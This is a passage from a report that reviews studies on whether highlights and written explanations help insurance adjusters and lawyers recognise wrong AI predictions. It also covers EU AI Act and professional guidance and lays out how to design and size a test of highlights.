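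Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues estimate that referring only the model's errors to people would cut review time from 123 hours for the whole test set to 14 hours. The best referral model in their experiment, a fine-tuned GPT-3.5, found only 30% of the errors, so this saving remains hypothetical.

### Confidence is not evidence of better judgment

Some studies ask professionals how confident they are in a prediction before and after they see an explanation. *Artificial Intelligence and Renegotiation of Commercial Lease Contracts* (Parton, D'Ovidio and colleagues, 2022) describes the Italian project A.I.A.Co., which built a model to suggest how far a judge should reduce a commercial tenant's rent because of the pandemic. The researchers invented 600 cases, each with 25 features such as the rent and the tenant's lost income, and trained the model on the 557 decisions they received from thirty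 judges.

They then surveyed 138 people with legal backgrounds, about two-thirds of them judges, legal scholars or lawyers. Each participant read one invented case with the model's proposed reduction and rated their confidence in that reduction from 1 to 5, before and after seeing the three features that SHAP ranked as most important. The explanation named features of the case rather than highlighting passages, but it raises the same question as a highlight. The judges' confidence rose markedly, while other groups' confidence hardly changed.

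Parton and colleagues treat the increase as support for their hypothesis that explanations make people more confident in the prediction. But the increase doesn't show that the judges got better at deciding when to follow the model. An explanation that helps with this should raise confidence in right predictions and lower it in wrong ones. Everyone saw a single prediction, so the survey couldn't show whether the judges' confidence would have fallen if the prediction had been wrong.

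The explanation also gave the judges little help in checking the predicted rent reduction. Across the model as a whole, lost income, support payments and the rent account for more than 71% of the prediction. Most judges would expect these features to matter, so a list of them is reassuring, but a judge can't tell from the list whether to reduce the rent by 20% or 40%. On average, the model differed from the judges who had decided the training cases by about 11 percentage points, or about €600 for the monthly rent of €5,600 in one of the invented cases. The list could look equally sensible when the model was much further off.

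The participants also saw how the prediction would change if one of the three features were different. Judges rated the usefulness of these comparisons at 4.25 out of 5, and law students at 3.50. A comparison could reveal an obvious fault, such as a proposed reduction that grows when the tenant has lost less income. But the researchers again collected ratings and did not test whether judges would catch such a fault.

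An experiment with visual puzzles shows that confidence can rise while accuracy doesn't. In the first of three studies in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 master's students chose the missing panel in a pattern. They answered alone, again after seeing a model's choice, and a third time after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either written text or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the model, the visual counterpart of a text highlight.

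| Stage | Correct answers | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the model's choice | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The students became more accurate after seeing the model's choice, but their confidence didn't rise until they saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy further. When the model was wrong, they were right about 34% of the time both before and after the explanation. The sample is small and the task is far from legal work, but the researchers measured accuracy at each stage, unlike in the rent survey. If they had measured only confidence, they would have concluded that the explanations helped and the predictions didn't.

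### Convincing highlights on wrong predictions

The best account of how people use highlights to check predictions comes from outside law. In *Understanding the Cognitive Influences of Interpretability Features*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2023) showed 30 people summaries of medical articles, each with a topic that a model had assigned. All the participants had a graduate degree or were studying for one, mostly in information science or biomedicine. Each judged 24 of these topics, half of which were wrong. For 12 articles they saw only the summary and the topic, and for the other 12 they also saw the model's confidence and highlighted sentences, with stronger colours for more influential ones.

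| | Without highlights and confidence | With both |
|---|---|---|
| Right topics accepted | 68.3% | 71.7% |
| Wrong topics rejected | 51.7% | 54.5% |
| All decisions correct | 60.0% | 63.1% |
| Average time per article | 105 seconds | 120 seconds |
| Confidence in own decisions (1 to 7) | 3.70 | 5.17 |

The second row follows from the figures for accuracy and accepted topics, since half the topics were wrong. None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant, but participants became much more confident. They also worked more slowly with the added features, unlike the law students who answered questions about complaints. Because the highlights and confidence values always appeared together, we can't tell which slowed people down or made them more confident.

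In interviews afterwards, 25 of the 30 participants described using the highlights to question the model's topic. Sometimes the highlights helped participants recognize mistakes. In one case, a strongly highlighted sentence contained words related to the topic but was about future research, so the participant could see why the model was wrong. One participant concluded that the model was wrong whenever its most influential sentences made no sense.

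Other participants accepted wrong topics because they saw a high confidence value and the expected keywords in the highlighted sentences. The model predicted topics from individual words, without regard to their order or context, and these participants made the same mistake. Qu and colleagues report that some people without highlights made this mistake too, accepting "mortality" as the topic of an article about interviews with suicide survivors because it mentioned death. But in this classification, "mortality" means the number of deaths in a population. A program that highlights what influenced such a model would probably mark the sentences about death, which are the ones that mislead the reader.

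The same problem arises with any faithful attribution method that marks supporting text, not only with models that use individual words, because the method selects the text that pushed the model towards its answer. If the answer is wrong, that text may well be the most misleading in the document. When the model wrongly outputs "insured liable", the radio sentence is the best evidence for that answer, and so the sentence most likely to persuade the adjuster.

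All the wrong predictions in this experiment were also of a kind that highlights should be good at exposing. The model assigned an article a topic it wasn't about, so no passage justified the prediction. An adjuster or lawyer also has to catch the opposite mistake, where the model misses something in the file. In that case, the highlights supporting the prediction may give no indication of the text the model missed.

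Qu and colleagues describe similar results from earlier research. In a 2020 experiment by Carton, Mei and Resnick on toxic online comments, people often made mistakes because they ignored evidence in unmarked text. *Does the whole exceed its parts?*, a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, found that explanations helped on some tasks where people were more accurate than the model, but could also persuade people too easily. In studies of fake hotel reviews, Lai and colleagues found that when the model was more accurate than people, explanations could make people more accurate than they were alone, but still less accurate than the model. The people checking contracts also ended up between their unaided accuracy and the model's, but the explanations did not clearly help them.

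Even good highlights don't necessarily make people more accurate. *HoT* cites an experiment on good and poor highlights, *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (2019), in which crowd workers who saw only good highlights were no more accurate than those who saw none.

### Written explanations of admission questions

The largest improvement in error recovery comes from an experiment that used written explanations instead of highlights. In their third study, Cohen and colleagues gave ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, to 80 bachelor's and master's students with backgrounds in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. The students worked with predictions from ChatGPT-5, and the researchers chose the questions so that it was right on six and wrong on four. Students earned ten shekels for each correct answer, and each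 saw one of four kinds of help.

| Help | Correct predictions followed | Error recovery | All answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With a probability for each possible answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| With an explanation written by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With an explanation written by the model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The model was right 60% of the time, so overall accuracy for the group in the last row is 0.60 × 0.892 + 0.40 × 0.475 = 0.535 + 0.190 = 72.5%. No other group beat the model's 60%. The explanations also improved both parts of the sum, which is what an organisation should want. In the contract experiment, by contrast, people with highlights followed more correct predictions but may also have left more errors uncorrected.

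Even so, students with the model's explanations gave a wrong answer on 52.5% of the questions that the model got wrong. Their success also depended on the model being fairly inaccurate. If people followed and corrected predictions at the same rates with a model that was right 95% of the time, they would score 0.95 × 0.892 + 0.05 × 0.475 = 87.1%, well below the model alone. At these rates, people with the model do better than the model alone only if its accuracy is below about 81%. This is a rough calculation, because people might well follow a better model more often.

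The students were not lawyers, and LSAT logic questions require no knowledge of law. Each question contains a short argument and all the information needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of an explanation with a few sentences of text. In a liability claim, the adjuster may have to compare the explanation with a police report, two statements and the insurer's rules, and the explanation may leave out one of these sources.

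We also have reason to doubt that the explanations mainly helped students find flaws in the model's reasoning. The students took the test in English. The researchers recruited them through university mailing lists and asked for sufficient English but didn't test it, so some students may simply have used the explanations to understand the questions. No group answered the questions without AI, so we also don't know how many of the model's errors the students would have avoided on their own.

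The result for verbal questions didn't hold for pictures. Cohen and colleagues ran a second puzzle study with 100 students, again with six right and four wrong predictions. Students who saw written explanations followed 84.2% of the correct predictions but corrected only 16.2% of the errors. Those who saw probabilities for each answer followed 75.8% and corrected 37.5%. The differences between groups in the share of errors corrected were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055).

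One possible reason is that an explanation in words is easier to check against a verbal argument than against a picture. This would favour written explanations in law, where the evidence is mostly text. But the puzzle explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model than ChatGPT-5, so they may have been worse. The puzzle model also often spread its probabilities over several answers, while ChatGPT-5 often gave its wrong answers very high probabilities. A lawyer can't use a probability to recognise an error if wrong answers get probabilities as high as right ones.

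### Explanations with the source documents beside them

The LSAT students had the whole argument in front of them, but in fact-checking, as in many legal tasks, the evidence is in separate documents that people may not read. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 crowd workers eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with a model's verdict of true or false and its certainty. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could also open two source documents on the same screen. They then chose to use the verdict or ask for more research.

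One group saw a written explanation of the verdict, another saw one of why the model was more or less certain, and a third saw neither. The certainty explanations were the closest to highlights, because a program first picked out agreeing or conflicting phrases in the claim and the documents, and the model then generated a description of how those phrases affected its certainty.

| Explanation | Correct verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used |
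|---|---|---|
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Of the model's certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |

People could clearly tell right verdicts from wrong ones to some extent, but neither kind of explanation made a significant difference to how well they did so. The explanations seem to have made people slightly more or less inclined to side with the model overall, though these shifts could be due to chance. Some participants found the certainty explanations contradictory and confusing.

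Participants probably relied heavily on the documents, which they named as a basis for their decision in 67.8% of cases, more often than any other source of information. 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. Warren and colleagues contrast this with earlier studies in which only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources. Putting the documents on the same screen may explain the difference, but participants may also have been unusually diligent because they were paid and had no other tasks.

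Written explanations partly replaced reading the documents. Without an explanation, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those who had one. Those with an explanation did about as well as those without, despite reading less. But the two documents were short, and the researchers had told participants to treat them as reasonably reliable. An adjuster who reads less of a long file because the explanation seems sufficient could miss more.

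Warren and colleagues conclude that written explanations don't necessarily increase over-reliance when people can inspect the evidence. The figures fit that conclusion, but every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without them. People declined to use about 64% of the wrong verdicts, but they didn't necessarily find the right answer, since some may only have asked for more research. In a law firm, asking for more research would still be a useful response to a doubtful prediction.

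### When a highlight can expose an error

A bad highlight can warn a reader that a prediction is wrong only if she can judge the highlighted passage without reading the rest of the document, and if passages highlighted for wrong predictions look worse than those highlighted for right ones.

Document review often meets the first condition. An attorney can quickly see that a passage about lunch doesn't make an email responsive, although another passage in the same email might.

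Even when a contract clause is clear on its own and seems to settle a question, a reader may need the rest of the contract to judge whether a model's output is right. Suppose a model checks the statement that the recipient may keep a copy of confidential material. It outputs "contradicted" and highlights a clause that requires the recipient to destroy all copies. But a later clause allows the recipient's lawyers to keep one copy for their records, so the reader can't tell from the highlighted clause alone whether the output is right. An output of "not mentioned" is even harder to check from a highlight, because no passage can prove that something is absent from the rest of the contract.

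The second condition depends on why the model made its mistake. The highlight can look wrong if the model relied on irrelevant text, such as the driver's phone call, but it looks right if the model found the relevant text and misinterpreted it, as the contract model often seems to have done. The highlight then helps a reader find the passage but doesn't warn her about the error. She can still catch it by working out what the passage means before she considers the model's answer.

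It isn't enough for bad-looking highlights to be somewhat more common on wrong outputs. Suppose an adjuster follows the model unless the highlight looks bad, in which case she sets the output aside and decides the claim from the whole file. Let a be the model's accuracy and u her own accuracy when she does this. Let r be the share of right outputs with a bad-looking highlight, and w the same share of wrong outputs. Then:

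errors she corrects = (1 − a) × w × u

errors she introduces = a × r × (1 − u)

She improves on the model only if the first number is larger than the second, which means that

w / r > [a / (1 − a)] × [(1 − u) / u]

If the model is right on 80% of claims and she is right on 70%, the right-hand side is 4 × 0.43 = 1.7, so bad-looking highlights have to be at least 1.7 times as common on wrong outputs as on right ones. If the model is right on 95% of claims, they have to be about eight times as common.

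For example, suppose 60% of wrong outputs and 20% of right ones have bad-looking highlights. With the 80% model, she corrects 8.4 errors per 100 claims and introduces 4.8, so accuracy rises to 83.6%. With the 95% model, she corrects only 2.1 and introduces 5.7, so accuracy falls to 91.4%. Acting on the highlights can therefore go from raising accuracy to lowering it when the insurer upgrades to a better model, even if the highlights separate right outputs from wrong ones just as well as before.

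The calculation optimistically assumes that she is as accurate on the claims the model gets wrong as on the others. The contract experiment suggests that people and models can make mistakes on the same documents. If she decided only 35% of the model's errors correctly, then with the 80% model she would correct 4.2 errors per 100 claims and introduce 4.8, so acting on the highlights would make her decisions slightly less accurate overall.

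Too many bad highlights on right outputs would also change how the adjuster uses the software. Ten of the participants Qu and colleagues interviewed lost trust in the system because of its mistakes, such as highlighted sentences that made no sense, and one said they had stopped using it after obvious mistakes. *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* suggests that workers may have learned to ignore useless highlights and look elsewhere in the document. This might be an improvement if the adjuster reads the whole file instead, but she would no longer notice the few bad highlights that do signal an error.

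Simpler warnings may sometimes work better than highlights. When the contract model outputs "contradicted", it is right only 68.7% of the time, compared with 92.5% for "supported" and 93.0% for "not mentioned". A lawyer who knows this can give every "contradicted" output a full reading, even if the highlighted clause looks convincing.

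## What adjusters and lawyers need from an explanation

Most of the claims staff interviewed at one Swiss insurer misunderstood the AI they worked with, and some changed how they wrote to suit it. Benk, Weibel and Ferrario (2022) interviewed 14 of the company's employees for *Creative Uses of AI Systems and their Explanations*. Nine worked on models or the data for them. The other five handled claims with a program that classifies each claim from a written description of the damage, for example to a car. The researchers also watched these five work by video.

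Four of the five thought the program looked for keywords, although it applied machine learning to the whole text. Some therefore typed a keyword first and then the description, and one said the program got confused when people wrote too much. Others wrote as much as they could to help the colleagues who would deal with the claim later.

Benk and colleagues warn that highlights could strengthen adjusters' belief that keywords influence the model. An adjuster might begin her note on the driver's claim with "RADIO". The word may well affect the model's output, and the program then highlights it, which she takes as proof that she was right. If the insurer later trains a new model on such notes, that model will learn partly from her shorthand.

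The researchers showed the five claims staff pictures of two possible explanations, one with highlighted words and one describing how a different input would have changed the output. All five said they would like explanations, but some wouldn't have time to read one for every case, one wanted them mostly out of curiosity, and another thought new staff would benefit most. People often welcome a feature in an interview and then ignore it at work, so this is weak evidence that the staff would use highlights.

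The claims staff trusted the process more than the AI. One didn't trust the AI at all but trusted colleagues to finish the case correctly, and another said a wrong output was no problem because claims managers would adjust it. This attitude is reasonable when a program only sorts claims, but it would be riskier with liability predictions, because the manager might assume that whoever handled the claim first had already checked the output.

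### Contract reviewers and developers

*Dancing with the AI Devil* (Mikhail, Roegiest and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with nine users of Kira, software that finds clauses in contracts. All nine trained the software to find new kinds of clause by marking examples. The abstract calls them all legal professionals, but only five had a legal background. Three of the four researchers worked for the company that makes Kira.

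All nine found the accuracy scores that Kira displayed reassuring, although they sometimes struggled to understand them. They realised that a score might not hold for a type of document that was absent from the model's training data, and they made spot checks to avoid relying on the software too much.

Participants seem to have learned more from the list of the model's mistakes than from the scores. Kira shows the clauses it marked wrongly and the ones it missed, and users can click on each to see it in the contract. Participants compared missed clauses with similar ones the model had found and worked out what made the difference. One traced some misses to errors in scanned text and kept notes on which documents caused trouble. An adjuster could learn in the same way from a collection of the model's past errors, but not from a highlight on the current claim.

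One participant used the comparison to check their own highlighting and saw how much they had missed that Kira would have marked. This can be useful because people miss clauses. But reviewers who see every disagreement as their own mistake will stop correcting the software.

The people who build such systems are often dissatisfied too. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 developers and researchers between December 2023 and September 2024. All of them had used methods that change the text and observe the output, most often SHAP or LIME. Eleven found the available methods insufficient for their purposes. They wanted explanations to be faithful and simple, and complained that they had no agreed way to tell whether an explanation was good. They also found that explanations they understood could be unclear to their clients.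 None of the 15 was an adjuster or a practising lawyer, so the interviews are better evidence of the difficulty of building explanations than of what professionals need.

### Five requirements

The interviews and the experiments suggest five things that an explanation should provide. Nobody has tested all five together.

An explanation should mark whole sentences and show them in the document. The legal expert who judged highlights in human rights cases rejected many because they were fragments. Kira's users often marked more text for the model than they would have for a person, because they wanted to include the context. Whole sentences might also be less likely than fragments to make people think the software matches keywords.

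An explanation should show passages against the output as well as passages for it. The adjuster needs to see the passage about the grey car as well as the one about the radio, and earlier experiments found that people overlook evidence in unmarked text. But an insurer can't rely on negative scores to find the opposing passages, because the Swiss court models were no better than chance at recognising them. A separate search for everything in the file that favours the driver would be safer, since it wouldn't depend on how the liability model scored the text.

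The source should be on the same screen as the output. Most participants in the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues opened the source when it was displayed there. This is especially important for citations, because a real citation can still fail to support the claim.

The software should also warn users about uncertainty in terms they understand. Error counts from the organisation's own files, such as "on our last 100 claims with this output, the model was wrong 31 times", would be easier to use than a percentage beside each output. A percentage alone isn't enough, because Kira's users were reassured by scores they didn't fully understand, and the contract model's confidence didn't correlate with whether it was right.

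Finally, the organisation should keep a record of the output and highlights the user saw, and of the model version that produced them. Highlights can change between runs or after retraining, so if the driver complains a year later, rerunning the model may produce a different explanation from the one that influenced the adjuster.

### Four people with different questions

The same explanation won't serve everyone involved in a claim or a lawsuit, because they have to decide different things.

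| Person | What they have to decide | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Adjuster | Whether to follow this output | Passages for and against it, and how often such outputs are wrong |
| Supervising lawyer | Whether a colleague's work is safe to sign | What the colleague saw, what she checked and where she overrode the software |
| Auditor | Whether the system is acceptable across many files | Error rates, faithfulness tests and the records of individual decisions |
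| Affected person | Whether to contest the decision | The reasons and facts behind it, and the part the software played |

Faithfulness matters most to the auditor. She needs to know if the model relies on same-day phone calls, even though the adjusters decide most of those claims correctly. She also has time to delete passages and rerun the model on hundreds of files, which an adjuster can't do during a working day.

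A highlight on a finished memo shows a supervising lawyer only that the software marked a relevant passage, not whether her colleague read the rest of the contract. A record of the documents he opened would help a little more, although he may have opened some without reading them properly.

The driver needs the insurer's reasons. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. A copy of his statement with the sentence about the radio highlighted would not enable him to do that. He would need to know that the insurer held him liable for inattention, whether it considered the grey car, and whether an adjuster decided the claim or merely approved the model's output.

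### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act sets its strictest rules for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 13, providers must make these systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, and override it. This comes close to legally requiring appropriate reliance. The Act doesn't prescribe highlights, and highlights that led adjusters to accept more wrong outputs would work against Article 14.

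These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus, moved their starting date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The duties will apply to systems already on the market by then only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Most of the software discussed here seems to fall outside the high-risk class. According to EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, the high-risk use in insurance is risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the Annex III list as exhaustive, and that list does not include programs that assign liability for car accidents.

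For legal work, Annex III lists systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. It doesn't mention private legal work, such as a law firm predicting a judgment to advise its client. The same model could be high-risk if a vendor sells it to courts, because the classification depends on the intended purpose.

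A court couldn't avoid the rules for high-risk AI by having a judge approve each output. The European Commission states in its draft guidelines that human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose and so can't by itself make the system low-risk. Providers can claim an exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks, and ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* gives document classification as an example. But the draft treats several components as one system if their combined output materially influences a decision, so a vendor probably couldn't claim the exemption by calling the highlighter a reading aid if the predictor used with it recommended a result.

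Article 86 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by RGPD, lets a person significantly affected by a decision ask the organisation that made it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. An organisation could provide these in plain prose. A highlight alone would be unlikely to meet the requirement, because it gives neither the reasons for the decision nor the part the software played in it.

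The start date of this right is a little unclear. The Omnibus postpones three sections of Chapter III, but according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right is in Chapter IX, which has applied since August 2026. However, the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies them is in the postponed part, so someone affected by a listed system may have to wait until December 2027. The driver in the motor claim wouldn't have the right even then. The EU's data protection regulation might help him if the insurer decided his claim automatically, though an opinion piece published by AlgoSoc describes that regulation as more ambiguous about explanations.

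One duty in the Act does apply to insurers and law firms now. Any organisation that uses AI in its work must take measures to support its staff's AI literacy, whether or not the system is high-risk. The Omnibus softened this duty, so employers no longer have to guarantee a particular level of knowledge. An insurer whose claims staff think a language model matches keywords could start by correcting that misunderstanding.

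### Insurance supervisors and bar associations

Claims handling falls outside the AI Act's high-risk class, but EU insurers must still follow insurance law when they use AI for it. In August 2025, their European supervisor issued an opinion on how to apply that law to AI systems that the Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk. The supervisor asks for explainability, human oversight and record-keeping in proportion to the risk.

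In the United States, the states supervise insurers. The state regulators' association, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, and many states have since issued a version of it. The bulletin directs insurers to run a written programme for governing their AI systems, including those used for claims. Insurers must also still follow the laws against unfair claims practices, so an AI system's recommendation does not excuse a decision that breaks them.

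The main guidance for American lawyers is the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024. Under it, lawyers must understand the limits of the generative AI tools they use and check the output; how thoroughly depends on the tool and the task. Lawyers who manage others must set clear policies for using these tools. The opinion is advisory, but the ruling in *Farris* shows that courts also expect lawyers to check AI output.

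These documents require people to understand, check or override what the software produces, but none of them calls for text highlights. An organisation that buys highlights for this purpose has to show that they help.

### How to test highlights

An insurer can find out by giving its adjusters old claims on which it knows that the model is wrong, with highlights for some adjusters and not for others. It would proceed as follows:

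1. Collect closed claims that the model did not see in training. Two experienced adjusters decide each one independently, without the model's output, and the insurer drops the claims on which they disagree.
2. Run the model on the rest and keep its real outputs and highlights, both for the claims it gets right and for those it gets wrong.
3. Randomly assign the participating adjusters to see the output alone or the output with highlights. If there are enough people, a further group works without any output.
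4. Record each decision and the time it took, then calculate error recovery and the share of correct outputs followed in each group.

The first step matters because official answers can be wrong, as some were in the contract experiment. However, dropping disputed claims makes the test easier than daily work. In the second step, the insurer shouldn't create errors by swapping labels on claims the model got right, because a highlight for an answer the model never gave may look much less convincing than the highlights for its real mistakes.

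To isolate the effect of the highlights, a study needs a group that sees the model's output without them, which Kenny and Shah's pilot lacked. A group that sees no output shows how many of the model's errors adjusters would have made themselves.

The insurer should also keep the model's usual error rate in the test. Choosing claims so that half of the outputs are wrong would save time, but adjusters would soon notice and become more suspicious than they are at work. They should know that some outputs are wrong, but not which ones or how many.

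### How many claims the test needs

Let p₁ be error recovery without highlights and p₂ error recovery with them. The number of wrong predictions each group must judge is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% if highlights make no difference. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For a rise from 40% to 55%, n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2475) / 0.0225, which is about 170.

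Adjusters have to judge the correct outputs too. If the model is right on 80% of claims, each group needs 170 / 0.20 = 850 judgments to include 170 of wrong outputs, or 1,700 judgments across both groups. The table shows how quickly these numbers grow for smaller effects and more accurate models.

| Rise in error recovery | Wrong predictions per group | Judgments per group, model 80% accurate | Judgments per group, model 95% accurate |
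|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 55% | 170 | 850 | 3,400 |
| 40% to 50% | 385 | 1,925 | 7,700 |
| 40% to 45% | 1,530 | 7,650 | 30,600 |

The formula assumes that every judgment is independent, which isn't true if each adjuster judges many claims. A careful adjuster will catch more errors than a hurried one throughout the test, so her tenth judgment adds less information than a first judgment by someone else. To allow for this, multiply n by

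1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of wrong predictions each adjuster judges and ρ measures how similar one adjuster's judgments are to each other, from 0 for no more alike than other people's to 1 for identical.

Suppose each adjuster judges 50 claims, ten of them with wrong predictions, and ρ is 0.05. The multiplier is 1.45, so each group needs about 247 wrong predictions instead of 170. Twenty-five adjusters per group would provide 250. At about two minutes per claim, roughly what adjusters took in Kenny and Shah's pilot, the test would take 50 people 100 minutes each, or about 83 hours in total. A large insurer can spare that much staff time, but the same test would take 1,250 hours at a law firm whose contracts take half an hour each.

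A small firm can't make up for having few adjusters by giving each one more claims. With five adjusters per group and the same ρ, even an unlimited number of claims would give only as much information as 5 / 0.05 = 100 independent judgments. The firm would do better to have each adjuster decide some claims with highlights and others without, so that her carefulness affects both sides of the comparison. But an adjuster used to highlights may read differently when they disappear, so half the staff should start without them.

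The errors also need to be varied. If all 50 adjusters judged the same ten wrong outputs, the insurer would learn little about other errors. It could instead use 125 different errors, with two adjusters in each group judging each one. Using the same claims in both groups ensures that neither gets an easier set.

### Reading the result

Suppose a model is 80% accurate and highlights raise the share of its errors that adjusters correct from 40% to 55%. If adjusters still follow 90% of its correct outputs, the accuracy of their final decisions rises from 80% (0.72 + 0.08) to 83% (0.72 + 0.11). But if the highlights also make them reject more correct outputs, so that they follow only about 86%, the gain disappears. The insurer should decide beforehand how much extra time or how many new mistakes it would accept for each additional error corrected.

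Finding no significant difference doesn't prove that highlights are harmless. With 170 independent judgments of wrong predictions per group and a recovery rate of about 40% in both, the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly ten percentage points worse with highlights to ten points better. An insurer that mainly wants to save time should decide in advance how large a loss in error recovery it could tolerate, and make the test big enough to rule out a larger one.

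The result also applies only to the model and display tested. A new version may make fewer and different errors, and the highlights on those errors may look better or worse. For repeat tests, the insurer can keep a set of recent wrong outputs and replace the claims that adjusters have already seen.
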